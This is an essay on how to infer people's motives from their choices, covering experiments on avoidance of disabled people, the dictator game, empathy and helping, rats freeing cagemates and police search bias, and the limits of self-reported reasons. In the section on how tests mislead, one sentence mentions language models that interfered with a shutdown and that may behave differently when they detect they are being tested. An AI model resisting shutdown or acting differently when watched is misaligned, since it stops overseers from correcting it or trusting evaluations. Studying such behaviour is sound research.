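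The investigator should write down what each motive predicts before she looks at the result, because it is easy to reconcile a result with a favourite explanation afterwards. If the man keeps going on Tuesdays, someone who thought he was fond of his colleague can say he is too shy to follow her. If he switches, someone who thought he went for the exercise can say the gym is quieter on Thursdays. Either explanation might be true, but it would need its own evidence. Writing the predictions down may also show that the motives predict the same choice, in which case the test isn't worth running.

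Nobody can observe the same man on the same evening both with his colleague at the gym and without her. Experimenters therefore usually assign people at random to one of two versions of a situation. The two groups then differ only by chance in other respects, so if they choose differently, the change in the situation is probably the cause.

### An excuse to sit elsewhere

In "Avoidance of the Handicapped" (1979), Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck, Angelo Strenta and Steven Mentzer looked for a motive that few people would admit to. Participants chose between two places to watch a film. One person was already sitting at each, and one of the two appeared to be disabled. For some participants both screens showed the same film, and for others the films were different. The experimenters varied which film played on the disabled person's side.

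If people care only about the films, about half should still sit beside the disabled person when the films differ, even if one film is much more popular. If 80 per cent prefer a comedy, 80 per cent will sit there when the comedy is on that side and 20 per cent when it is on the other, an average of 50 per cent across the two arrangements. If people want to avoid the disabled person and don't mind showing it, few should sit there whether or not the films differ. But if they want to avoid the disabled person without appearing to, they should do so mainly when the films differ, because they can then say they preferred the other film.

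When both screens showed the same film, 58 per cent sat beside the disabled person, compared with only 17 per cent when the films differed. The groups were small, but a second study by the same researchers also found more avoidance when the films differed.

No single choice could have shown this motive. Someone who sits elsewhere when the films differ may prefer the other film, and someone who sits beside the disabled person when the films are the same looks friendly, or at least indifferent. The evidence comes from comparing the two versions. Taste in films can't explain why so few people sat beside the disabled person when the films differed. A wish to avoid disabled people isn't a full explanation either, because most people did sit there when the films were the same. People seem to have wanted both to avoid the disabled person and not to be seen doing so.

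The film experiment doesn't show whether participants were hiding their motive from the experimenter, the disabled person or themselves. It also doesn't show why they wanted to avoid disabled people, which is the next level up in the nested reasons described earlier. *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* (2003) lists the finding alongside evidence that disability can provoke disgust and anxiety as well as compassion and a desire to help, and notes that researchers have proposed several explanations for the negative reactions.

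### Choosing not to know

People can also use ignorance as an excuse. Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money each of the two players gets. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether people who are generous in this game really care about the result. In their basic version, option A paid the decider $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid both of them $5. About three-quarters of deciders chose B, giving up $1 so that the other player got $4 more.

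The deciders who chose B may have wanted the other player to do well. Or they may have wanted the extra dollar, but not if they knew that taking it would leave the other player with less. Both motives lead to B when the deciders can see both players' payoffs. In another version, the deciders still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but they didn't know what the other player would get. It was equally likely that A paid the other player $1 and B paid $5, as before, or the reverse. They could click a button to find out for free.

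A decider who cares about the other player should click, because clicking is free and gives an even chance of learning that A is better for both of them. A decider who only wants to avoid knowingly doing harm should take the $6 without clicking. In the experiment, 44 per cent of deciders didn't click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, fewer than 40 per cent chose B, about half the earlier share.

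Larson and Capra (2009), in their comment *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the study with a double-blind procedure, in case participants were mainly worried about what the experimenters thought of them. Their design also controlled for other explanations, and they confirmed the result. But people can leave a payoff hidden without a moral reason. In *First Show Me the Money*, Moradi and Nesterov hid the decider's own payoff, and 34 per cent left it hidden. Few people need the excuse that they didn't know how much they would earn. Some may have been careless, and others may have preferred not to know what their generosity would cost. So we should not assume that everyone who left the other player's payoff hidden was avoiding an uncomfortable fact.

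### Helping when it is easy to leave

The dictator game shows that some generosity depends on the giver having no excuse not to give. Daniel Batson, an American psychologist, asked whether people ever help purely for the sake of the person they are helping. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he contrasts this idea with La Rochefoucauld's view that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain from which we hope to gain. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern, an emotion felt on behalf of someone in need, makes us desire that person's welfare as an end in itself.

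A person might help someone who is suffering out of concern for him, or to relieve her own distress at seeing him suffer. Both motives predict that she will help if she would otherwise have to keep watching. They predict different choices if she can leave, because leaving would relieve her distress just as effectively as helping would, but it would do nothing for him.

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues published two experiments based on this idea. Female students watched a young woman, Elaine, appear to receive painful electric shocks while she did a memory task. After two rounds, the experimenters asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students had been told they would have to watch only those two rounds, so they could leave easily. Others expected to have to watch the remaining rounds if they refused. In one of the experiments, the researchers varied empathy by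 telling students that Elaine's values and interests were either like or unlike their own.

The table gives the two explanations' predictions, followed by the share of students who offered to take the shocks.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | Both predict little help. **18% helped** | Both predict much help. **64% helped** |
| High empathy | Own distress predicts little help; concern for Elaine predicts much. **91% helped** | Both predict much help. **82% helped** |

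The explanations predict different choices only for the students who felt high empathy and could easily leave, and ten of those 11 students (91 per cent) helped. Students with little empathy helped much less when they could leave, so the experimenters had made leaving a real alternative. If being able to leave had made no difference to them, the 91 per cent could have meant only that nobody saw leaving as an escape. Each of the other figures also comes from just 11 students.

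The other experiment varied how students interpreted their feelings. The researchers gave them all a placebo. They told some students that it would cause warmth and sensitivity, so that these students would attribute any such feelings to the pill and see their reaction to Elaine as distress. They told the others that it would cause uneasiness, so that these students would see their reaction as empathy. When leaving was easy, 83 per cent of those who saw their reaction as empathy helped, compared with 33 per cent of those who saw it as distress.

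But a student who leaves the room may still remember Elaine, so she might help in order to avoid that memory. Later experiments also varied how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds, and those who felt more empathy helped more even when they expected this to be easy. People might also help because they fear what others would think of a refusal. Batson and his colleagues tested this by arranging for nobody to know whether a participant had refused, and people who felt more empathy were again more likely to help.

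Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, proposed a different selfish motive. He argued that empathy with a suffering person makes us sad, and that we help because we have learned that it cheers us up. If so, empathic people should help less when helping can't improve their mood. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These people helped less often, even when they felt a good deal of empathy. In 1989 Batson's group instead told some participants that they would soon have an experience that would lift their spirits, whether or not they helped. If empathic people help only to cheer themselves up, expecting this experience should give them less reason to help, but they still helped more than less empathic participants did.

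The two results are hard to reconcile, and I would not treat either as decisive. Talk of a mood-fixing drug may also distract people from the person in need, and the promise of a good mood later may do little to relieve sadness now.

Another proposal was that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's joy when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this. In one, some participants expected to hear how the woman they could help was getting on, and others knew they would never hear. People who help in order to share the joy should be less willing to help if they will never hear. In the other two, participants learned that a needy person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of improvement, then chose whether to get an update on that person. People who want to share the joy should want the update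 more as good news becomes more likely. None of the three experiments produced the results this explanation predicted.

In 1997, Cialdini's group objected to how Batson had varied empathy. When we feel for someone, we may also come to see part of ourselves in her, so helping her may not be selfless. Telling students that Elaine shares their values could easily have this effect. Cialdini's group measured this sense of oneness and found that once they took it into account, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help. Batson and his colleagues replied the same year with experiments that varied empathy and, separately, whether the person in need belonged to the participant's own group. Empathy increased helping, and their measures of oneness did not explain the increase.

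In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) judged the support for the empathy-altruism hypothesis impressive and concluded that people help from several kinds of motive, some of them altruistic. The evidence rules out the simplest selfish explanation fairly convincingly. But the wider case for altruism relies on eliminating selfish motives one by one, so its strength depends on whether the researchers tested all the plausible ones.

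### Rats that free their companions

A rat can't tell an experimenter whether it feels sorry for another rat, so researchers have to change the situation and see what it does. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which they had shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do this regularly, after about a week on average.

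The rats might have liked opening doors, or wanted to get at whatever was in the tube. So the researchers gave other rats an empty tube, a tube with a toy rat in it, or an empty tube with a cagemate on the far side of a perforated screen. Only 5 of these 40 rats came to open the door regularly. This is good evidence that the first rats opened it because a cagemate was trapped inside, but a rat might free its cagemate just to have company.

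To test that, the researchers changed the tube so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door spent about four weeks with a cagemate trapped in the tube and four weeks with an empty tube, in an order that varied between rats. They kept opening the door for a cagemate they could not join, but eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

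In another test, rats had two tubes to open, one with a cagemate inside and the other with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast, and let the cagemate have some of the chocolate in about half the trials. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that freeing a cagemate was worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. However, the rats could open both tubes, so they never had to choose between them.

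Alan Silberberg and his colleagues challenged the test with the separate arena in 2014. All nine rats in that test had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them company, so they may have kept opening it out of habit. Silberberg's team trained rats with the separate arena from the start, and these rats did not learn to open the door. Rats that had learned to open it earlier kept touching it even when this no longer freed another rat. The freed rats also often went back into the tube, which suggests that after a while they did not find it very unpleasant. The team argued that a trapped rat at first leaves the tube because it is afraid of a new place, and that once the fear fades, both rats are mostly looking for company.

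Later experiments have not settled the matter. The review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes one in which a rat could pull a chain to release another from a chamber of water into a third chamber, where the two could not meet. Rats still pulled the chain, which counts against company as the motive. But the review also describes a follow-up in which rats that had freed cagemates opened empty tubes just as often and as quickly, which looks more like habit. By contrast, *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) reports that rats first trained to open the tube door opened it sooner and more often when a cagemate was inside than when the tube was empty.

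*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given an anxiety-reducing drug opened a tube to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate. They were evidently able to open the door, and a rat that wanted company should have opened it for the cagemate too. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats let a soaked companion out of a pool but did not open the same door when the pool was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues confirmed that rats prefer to release a wet rat over a dry one, but attributed the preference to a desire for company and an attraction to being near water. Adding water to the pool therefore changes more than the distress of the rat inside it.

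Even if the rats were not after company, they may not have cared about their cagemates. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues say that a rat may open the door to end its cagemate's distress or its own. The drug result fits both motives, because a calmer rat has less distress of its own and may also be less affected by its cagemate's. Batson separated these motives in people by letting them leave, but the free rat in the arena had nowhere to go. We would learn more about the rat's motive from a version with an exit than from another test of whether it wants company.

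### When nobody can run the experiment

In a mid-1990s count, 18 per cent of motorists on the I-95 motorway in Maryland were black, but black motorists made up 63 per cent of the drivers police searched there between 1995 and the start of 1999. Officers may have been prejudiced, or they may have wanted only to find drugs and used race as a clue, which economists call statistical discrimination. These are different motives, but both predict more searches of black drivers.

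The economist Gary Becker suggested in the 1950s that prejudice can be treated as a taste that people will pay to satisfy. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) applied this idea to the police. An officer who cares only about finding drugs will search a driver of any race if the chance of finding some is high enough to justify the trouble. An officer who is prejudiced against black drivers will search them on weaker suspicion, so he should find drugs on a smaller share of those he searches. This test, called the outcome test, compares how often searches succeed instead of how often they take place, and it doesn't require the researcher to know everything the officer saw.

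Knowles and colleagues reported that officers found drugs in 34 per cent of their searches of black drivers and 32 per cent of their searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Hispanic drivers the figure was 11 per cent, which suggests prejudice against them, although there were only 97 searches. The result also depends on what counts as a successful search. In the version published in 2001, Knowles and colleagues noted that if officers cared only about large finds, the same data would suggest bias against white drivers.

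Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that if searches of black and white drivers succeed equally often, the police have no need to search black drivers more. Knowles and colleagues reply that the success rates may be equal *because* the police search some drivers more. In their model, drivers consider the risk of a search when deciding whether to carry drugs. Suppose a driver gains 1 by carrying drugs undetected and loses 9 if an officer searches him. He breaks even when the chance of a search is 1 in 10. If he gained 3 instead, he would break even at 1 in 4. Officers have to search the second kind of driver more often to deter him, but both kinds can end up equally likely to be carrying drugs.

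This matters because the outcome test depends on the success rate for marginal drivers, those the officer only just thought worth searching, but the data show only the average success rate. In the model the two rates are equal, because any group that carried drugs more often would be searched more until its members cut back. If drivers do not respond this way, the average can mislead, as in this made-up example with two groups, A and B.

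| | Drivers searched, with the chance that each has drugs | Chance for the least suspicious driver searched | Searches that find drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair officer, group A | 100 at 30%, 100 at 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Fair officer, group B | 200 at 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Prejudiced officer, group A | 200 at 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Prejudiced officer, group B | 100 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 10% | 30% |

The fair officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying drugs is at least 30 per cent. His searches find drugs less often in group B only because group A includes some drivers who are very likely to be carrying them, but the outcome test would wrongly indicate that he is prejudiced against B. The prejudiced officer searches members of group B if their chance of carrying drugs is at least 10 per cent, but searches members of group A only if it is at least 30 per cent. His searches find drugs equally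 often in both groups, so the test would not detect his prejudice.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and they disagree about how serious it is here. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias*, show that the test still works if officers differ in their prejudices and drivers differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Dharmapala, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, points out that the police often never see a potential offender. Some drivers may therefore carry drugs no matter how suspicious they look, because the risk of meeting an officer is too small to deter them. When the model allows for this and for two levels of offence, the Maryland data are consistent with either prejudice against black men or no prejudice at all.

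In *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Anwar and Fang partly solve this problem by comparing officers of different races. In data from Florida, they found that officers of different races searched differently, but they found no significant evidence that some were more prejudiced than others. Their test can detect only relative prejudice, so it would miss a prejudice that all the officers shared.

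### How a test can mislead

A change in the situation may affect two motives at once. When Dana and colleagues hid the recipient's payoff, they gave deciders a way to avoid feeling selfish, but they also made it harder for the recipient to blame the decider, since a recipient who gets $1 can't be sure that the decider knew. *Face saving or fair minded* (2013) describes evidence that people share in the dictator game partly because they don't want an anonymous recipient to think badly of them. The drop in generosity could therefore come from either motive. To separate them, an experimenter could still hide the payoff but tell the recipient whether the decider had clicked to reveal it. Deciders worried about the recipient's opinion would then lose their excuse, while those who only wanted to avoid feeling selfish would keep it.

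A test can also create a new motive. The Maryland police began to record their searches in detail because of a lawsuit that accused them of racial profiling, so officers knew that people would examine the figures for bias. Knowles and colleagues warn that we therefore can't infer from their results how the police behaved before the lawsuit. An officer who was prejudiced in 1992 might have searched more evenly in 1995 to stay out of trouble. Tests on language models that interfered with a shutdown have the same problem if the models respond to signs that they are being tested.

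Even a well-designed test may explain a difference between groups without explaining why any one member acted as they did. In the film experiment, 42 per cent of people avoided the disabled person when the films were the same, and 83 per cent did when they differed. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that of every 83 people who sat elsewhere when the films differed, perhaps 42 would have done so without an excuse, and the other 41 did so only because the films differed. Some of those 41 may really have preferred the other film. The experiment therefore gives us rough odds for why any one of the 83 sat where she did, but it can't identify her reason.

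Testing the same individual in both versions of the situation helps. In the experiment with the separate arena, each of the nine rats had weeks with a full tube and weeks with an empty one, so the researchers could see that an individual rat's behaviour depended on what was in the tube. This is close to a but-for test on a single animal. Testing the same person in both versions is harder, because people may remember their previous choice and try to be consistent, or guess what the experimenter is after.

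Pooling can also hide opposing motives. Suppose one officer finds drugs on 20 per cent of the black drivers he searches and 40 per cent of the white drivers, while a colleague who searches just as many drivers of each race has the reverse figures. Together they find drugs on 30 per cent of each group, so the outcome test detects no prejudice, although both officers may be prejudiced. The Maryland records include the officers' names, so in principle a researcher could test each officer separately. But if an officer made only a dozen searches, the results would be too few to judge him by, and a driver who wants to know why he searched her car would need other evidence.

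## Asking people why they chose

The driver could ask the officer why he searched her car. Suppose he sincerely says that she seemed nervous. She learns more from his answer than she could have guessed only if he knows something about his decision that she doesn't, and he could be sincere without knowing any such thing.

To check a person's explanation of a choice, researchers have to establish what caused the choice without relying on what the person says. They can randomly vary one feature of the situation, see whether choices change with it, and then ask people whether it influenced them. If the feature made a difference and everyone says it didn't, at least some of them are wrong.

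People can explain a choice correctly by guessing, without looking into their own minds. Anyone could guess, for example, that an applicant's excellent exam results made her seem intelligent. So researchers also ask observers, who know the situation but didn't make the choice. If the choosers' answers are no more accurate than the observers', the researchers could have learned as much by asking only the observers.

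### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used both of these comparisons in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known critique of self-reports. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer those further to the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, from left to right. When the interviewers asked people to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look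 that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad.

Some of the people who denied that position affected their choice may have been right. If position had made no difference, the two pairs on the right would have attracted about 50 per cent of the choices. They attracted 71 per cent, so position probably changed the choices of at least a fifth of the group, or about 11 people. It may have changed many more, but we can't tell from these figures. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

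Nobody is sure why position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers are used to looking along a display before they decide, and so favour what they see last. Nakajima and colleagues think the hand shoppers use matters more. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two others put a blood-pressure cuff on one of people's arms to influence which hand they used to take goods from shelves. People who used their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and people who used their left took 63 per cent from the leftmost. The effect also varies by place. In Californian supermarkets, shoppers took more from the middle rows.

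Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in other studies. In one, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer, in this case Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

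In another study, students watched an interview in which a teacher with a foreign accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, disliking him had made them find these traits irritating. His accent and appearance were the same in the warm version, and most students who saw that version found them attractive.

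Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he hated was there. His theory about parties and his answer may well be right. But other people in his culture hold much the same theories, so an observer should be able to give the same answer.

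Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an outstanding academic record, whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each participant judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent the applicant was, and said how these facts had influenced each judgement. Observers who never saw the file said how such facts would influence such judgements.

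The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' reports compared with the actual effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had influenced their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, participants were hardly ever right about the influences, yet their reports still closely matched the observers' guesses.

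However, each correlation compares average answers about only five facts, and an average can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilt coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, so a participant who correctly said that the coffee made her like the applicant less would count as mistaken. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so those who read about the coffee could only guess how they would have judged the applicant without it. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised the statistics in 1978, and concluded from a reanalysis of this study that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

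Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't measure how often people are wrong in general. But Nisbett and Wilson were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect.

### Whether position was anyone's reason

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, defends the people who chose the stockings. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the only part a person could introspect. It also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection.

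Suppose a shopper felt each pair of stockings in turn, thought the last pair was a little softer, and chose it for that reason. Its position made her think it was softer, but softness was still her reason for choosing it, just as Othello acted on an infidelity that never happened. She could correctly say that she chose the pair for its softness. Her only mistake would be to deny that its position affected her choice.

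A second shopper might point to the last pair because she happened to be looking at it, and think of softness only when the interviewer asked for a reason. She would give the same answer as the first shopper, but hers would be confabulation. The study can't distinguish between the two shoppers, so it doesn't show that people were wrong about their motivating reasons. An experimenter could have people rate the softness of each pair as they reached it, before they knew they would have to choose. If the ratings rose from left to right, we would have more reason to believe people who said they chose the softest pair.

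Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object to how such studies measure awareness. They think a good measure should be reliable, ask about the information people actually used, do so as soon as possible, and give them the best chance of showing what they know. A question about position may not ask about the information people used. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and keeps the later one unless it seems worse, she will tend to choose a pair on the right without thinking about position. She can then deny that she chose by position and still describe accurately what she did.

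The philosopher Louise Antony raises a further objection in *Degraded conditions* (2014), her reply to their paper. She points out that people had no reason to prefer any of the four pairs, so they could not have found one by introspection. Introspection might still work well for someone who does have a reason. She suspects psychologists have mostly studied failures because it is easier to design an experiment in which people must be wrong than one in which they have a reason and the experimenter knows what it is.

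Antony's objection limits what we can conclude from the stockings experiment, but it doesn't show that self-reports are reliable in general. She also thinks introspection works poorly for hard and marginal decisions, which are often the ones investigators want to know about. An employer choosing between two equally good applicants is much like the shopper. If he says he chose one because she seemed more confident, the rejected applicant has good reason to wonder whether that was the real reason.

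### Explaining a choice one never made

In the stockings study, nobody could show that any particular explanation was false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues avoided this problem in a 2005 study (described in Johansson, *Choice Blindness*, 2006). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had preferred it. Each person did this 15 times, but on three occasions the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

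People noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps, even including suspicions they voiced only afterwards. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more with five seconds than with two. The similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

After most of the swaps, people explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so it can't have been their reason for choosing the other face. The researchers found no substantial difference between these explanations and those for ordinary choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

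Johansson takes this to cast doubt on explanations of ordinary choices too. He suggests that confabulation may be the norm, and that anyone who thinks a report is truthful needs to argue for it. We can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it is genuine, but explanations that sound alike can still have different sources. An eyewitness to an accident and someone who has only read about it may describe it in equal detail. The participants who mentioned the earrings were also looking at the wrong photograph while they answered. They might have known their reasons if the experimenter had asked before handing them a photograph. Vogel writes in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that researchers still know very little about how choice blindness arises or how it leads to confabulation.

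Some patients with severe epilepsy provide more extreme cases. Surgeons treated them by cutting the main bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the operation, whatever a patient sees to the left of the point he is looking at reaches only the right half of his brain, which controls the left hand but usually can't speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to pick out related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

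The experimenters knew that the left hand had chosen the shovel because of the snow. The half of the brain that answered had seen only the claw, and the patient made up a reason that fitted the claw. In another case, Gazzaniga gave the right half of a patient's brain a written instruction to walk. The patient stood up and said he was going to get a Coke.

Gazzaniga thinks everybody's left hemisphere contains a system, which he calls the interpreter, that makes sense of behaviour in this way. The cases show that someone can explain his own action fluently without having access to its cause or noticing that he lacks it. They are poor evidence about how often this happens in other people, because the surgeons had cut the connection that would normally have carried the information about the snow.

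### When people know their reasons

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that we should ask which introspective reports are accurate, instead of whether people can introspect at all. They modelled how people produce such reports and used the model to work out when the reports are reliable (Von Eckhardt 2017, *Introspection, psychology of*). Roughly, people can report what they attend to during a task if they think aloud or answer soon afterwards. If an interviewer asks about something they ignored, they have to guess, because they have no memory of attending to it. Someone who has just chosen a pair of stockings can probably say which pair she looked at first, but if she never thought about the pairs' positions, she has no memory of position influencing her choice.

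On this account, people should do much better when they have consciously weighed the relevant considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this sort of choice in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In two of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table compared the homes on nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

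The researchers used each participant's choices to calculate how much weight she gave each feature, then asked her how much she thought she had given it. Someone who nearly always took the larger home, for example, must have given a lot of weight to size. The calculated and reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

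Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Some had used a shortcut, such as relying on one feature or counting how many features favoured each home. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their method correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

When 147 decision scientists predicted how well the people choosing homes would know the weight they gave each feature, they expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. They may have been pessimistic partly because earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the features in the same way. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of their participants did, so the earlier researchers had probably misjudged what many people were doing and then marked their reports as wrong.

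Morris and colleagues also had observers estimate the weights. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, the observers' estimates correlated with the calculated weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants' own estimates. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that observers would do as well as participants, even though the observers in their own studies had much less information.

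This is the best evidence so far that people have some privileged knowledge of how they choose, but that knowledge may not come from introspection. A woman may know from experience that she hates small homes, and rely on that when she reports her weights. If so, we might expect people who had often chosen homes or films to be more accurate, and observers to do better when they resembled the person they were judging in ways such as age and background. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They suggest a stricter test, in which experimenters would change how people weigh the features, perhaps with a subtle visual cue, and see whether those people could report the change. This is easier with language models, because researchers can train preferences into them.

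The results may not apply to choices outside the laboratory, because a table with nine rows draws attention to features that people might otherwise take in without noticing. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others, so an investigator can't rely on someone's account just because that person is confident in their self-knowledge.

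Farber (2026) found less agreement between people's reports and their choices. In that study, 471 people chose between pairs of foods with nine features and then ranked the features by importance. The top of the ranking matched what their choices implied for only 12.9 per cent of them. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 to measure accurately how much weight one person gives each feature. Some of Farber's mismatches may therefore come from poor estimates of what people's choices implied.

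Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that people didn't notice or didn't think relevant, while Morris and colleagues studied considerations that people had in front of them and knew they were supposed to weigh. A person could be good at reporting the second kind and bad at reporting the first. The participants who sat away from a disabled person when a different film gave them an excuse could probably have said how much they cared about the film. Their reports of whether the disabled person had influenced them would be much less reliable, partly because they would have had a motive not to know.

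### Interpreting oneself, and making up one's mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we learn about our own decisions and beliefs much as we learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror, which few people would call introspection. Carruthers thinks we always learn about our decisions in a similar way, though from better evidence than a face in a mirror. We interpret our feelings, mental images and inner speech together with what we do. He says we mistake the result for direct knowledge because the interpretation is quick and we aren't aware of it.

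This would explain why people confabulate without realising it. A patient who explains why he chose a shovel would be doing what he always does to explain himself, but without a vital piece of evidence. Carruthers's opponents reply that people may detect their decisions directly when they can, and rely on interpretation when they can't. That theory also allows for confabulation, but it has to explain why people can't tell which method they are using.

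The results from Morris and colleagues don't settle the dispute. A woman choosing a home may have repeatedly said to herself, "too small". If she later interprets those words, she will know more about her choices than an observer who saw only which homes she picked, and Carruthers can accept that. A better test would have her speak her thoughts aloud and give the observer a recording. If she still did better than the observer, her advantage would be harder to explain by the words alone, although she would also have had images and feelings that the recording missed.

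Other philosophers think both sides pay too much attention to detection. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that when someone asks whether you believe something, you normally consider whether it is true, and so make up your mind. Something similar may happen when someone asks for your reasons. Victoria McGeer adds that we then try to live up to what we have said about ourselves. Suppose a manager says she hired an applicant for his experience. If she turns down a more experienced applicant next month, her colleagues will expect an explanation, so she has some reason to start hiring for experience even if she hadn't done so before.

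Some evidence suggests that people's explanations affect their attitudes in this way. In experiments published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg, with Hall, Johansson and others, asked participants questions about politics and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite position. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Those who didn't notice the change tended to shift towards the position they believed they had taken, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had given arguments.

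If the commitment view is right, a stated reason may predict what someone will do next even when it is wrong about why they made the earlier choice. To learn why the manager hired the first applicant, an investigator should therefore look at the choices she made before she explained herself, since her later choices may agree with her explanation only because she gave it.

For the same reason, asking for someone's reasons before running a separating test is risky. If the man who goes to the gym on Tuesdays has just told us he goes to lose weight, he may feel awkward about switching to Thursdays when his colleague does.

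### How to question someone

Asking people for their reasons before they have chosen is also risky, because it can change what they choose. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 43 female students rated five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student could then take one poster home. Of those who had written about their studies, 95 per cent took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64 per cent of those who had analysed their reasons.

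About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the other students were. Wilson and colleagues think these students had concentrated on what was easy to put into words, which wasn't necessarily what they liked, and that their old tastes later returned. The experiment was small, but a similar one with strawberry jam also found that analysing reasons changed people's preferences. An investigator should therefore ask someone for her reasons only after she has chosen. If people make the choice repeatedly, he can question only some of them and compare the two groups' later choices to see whether the questions had an effect.

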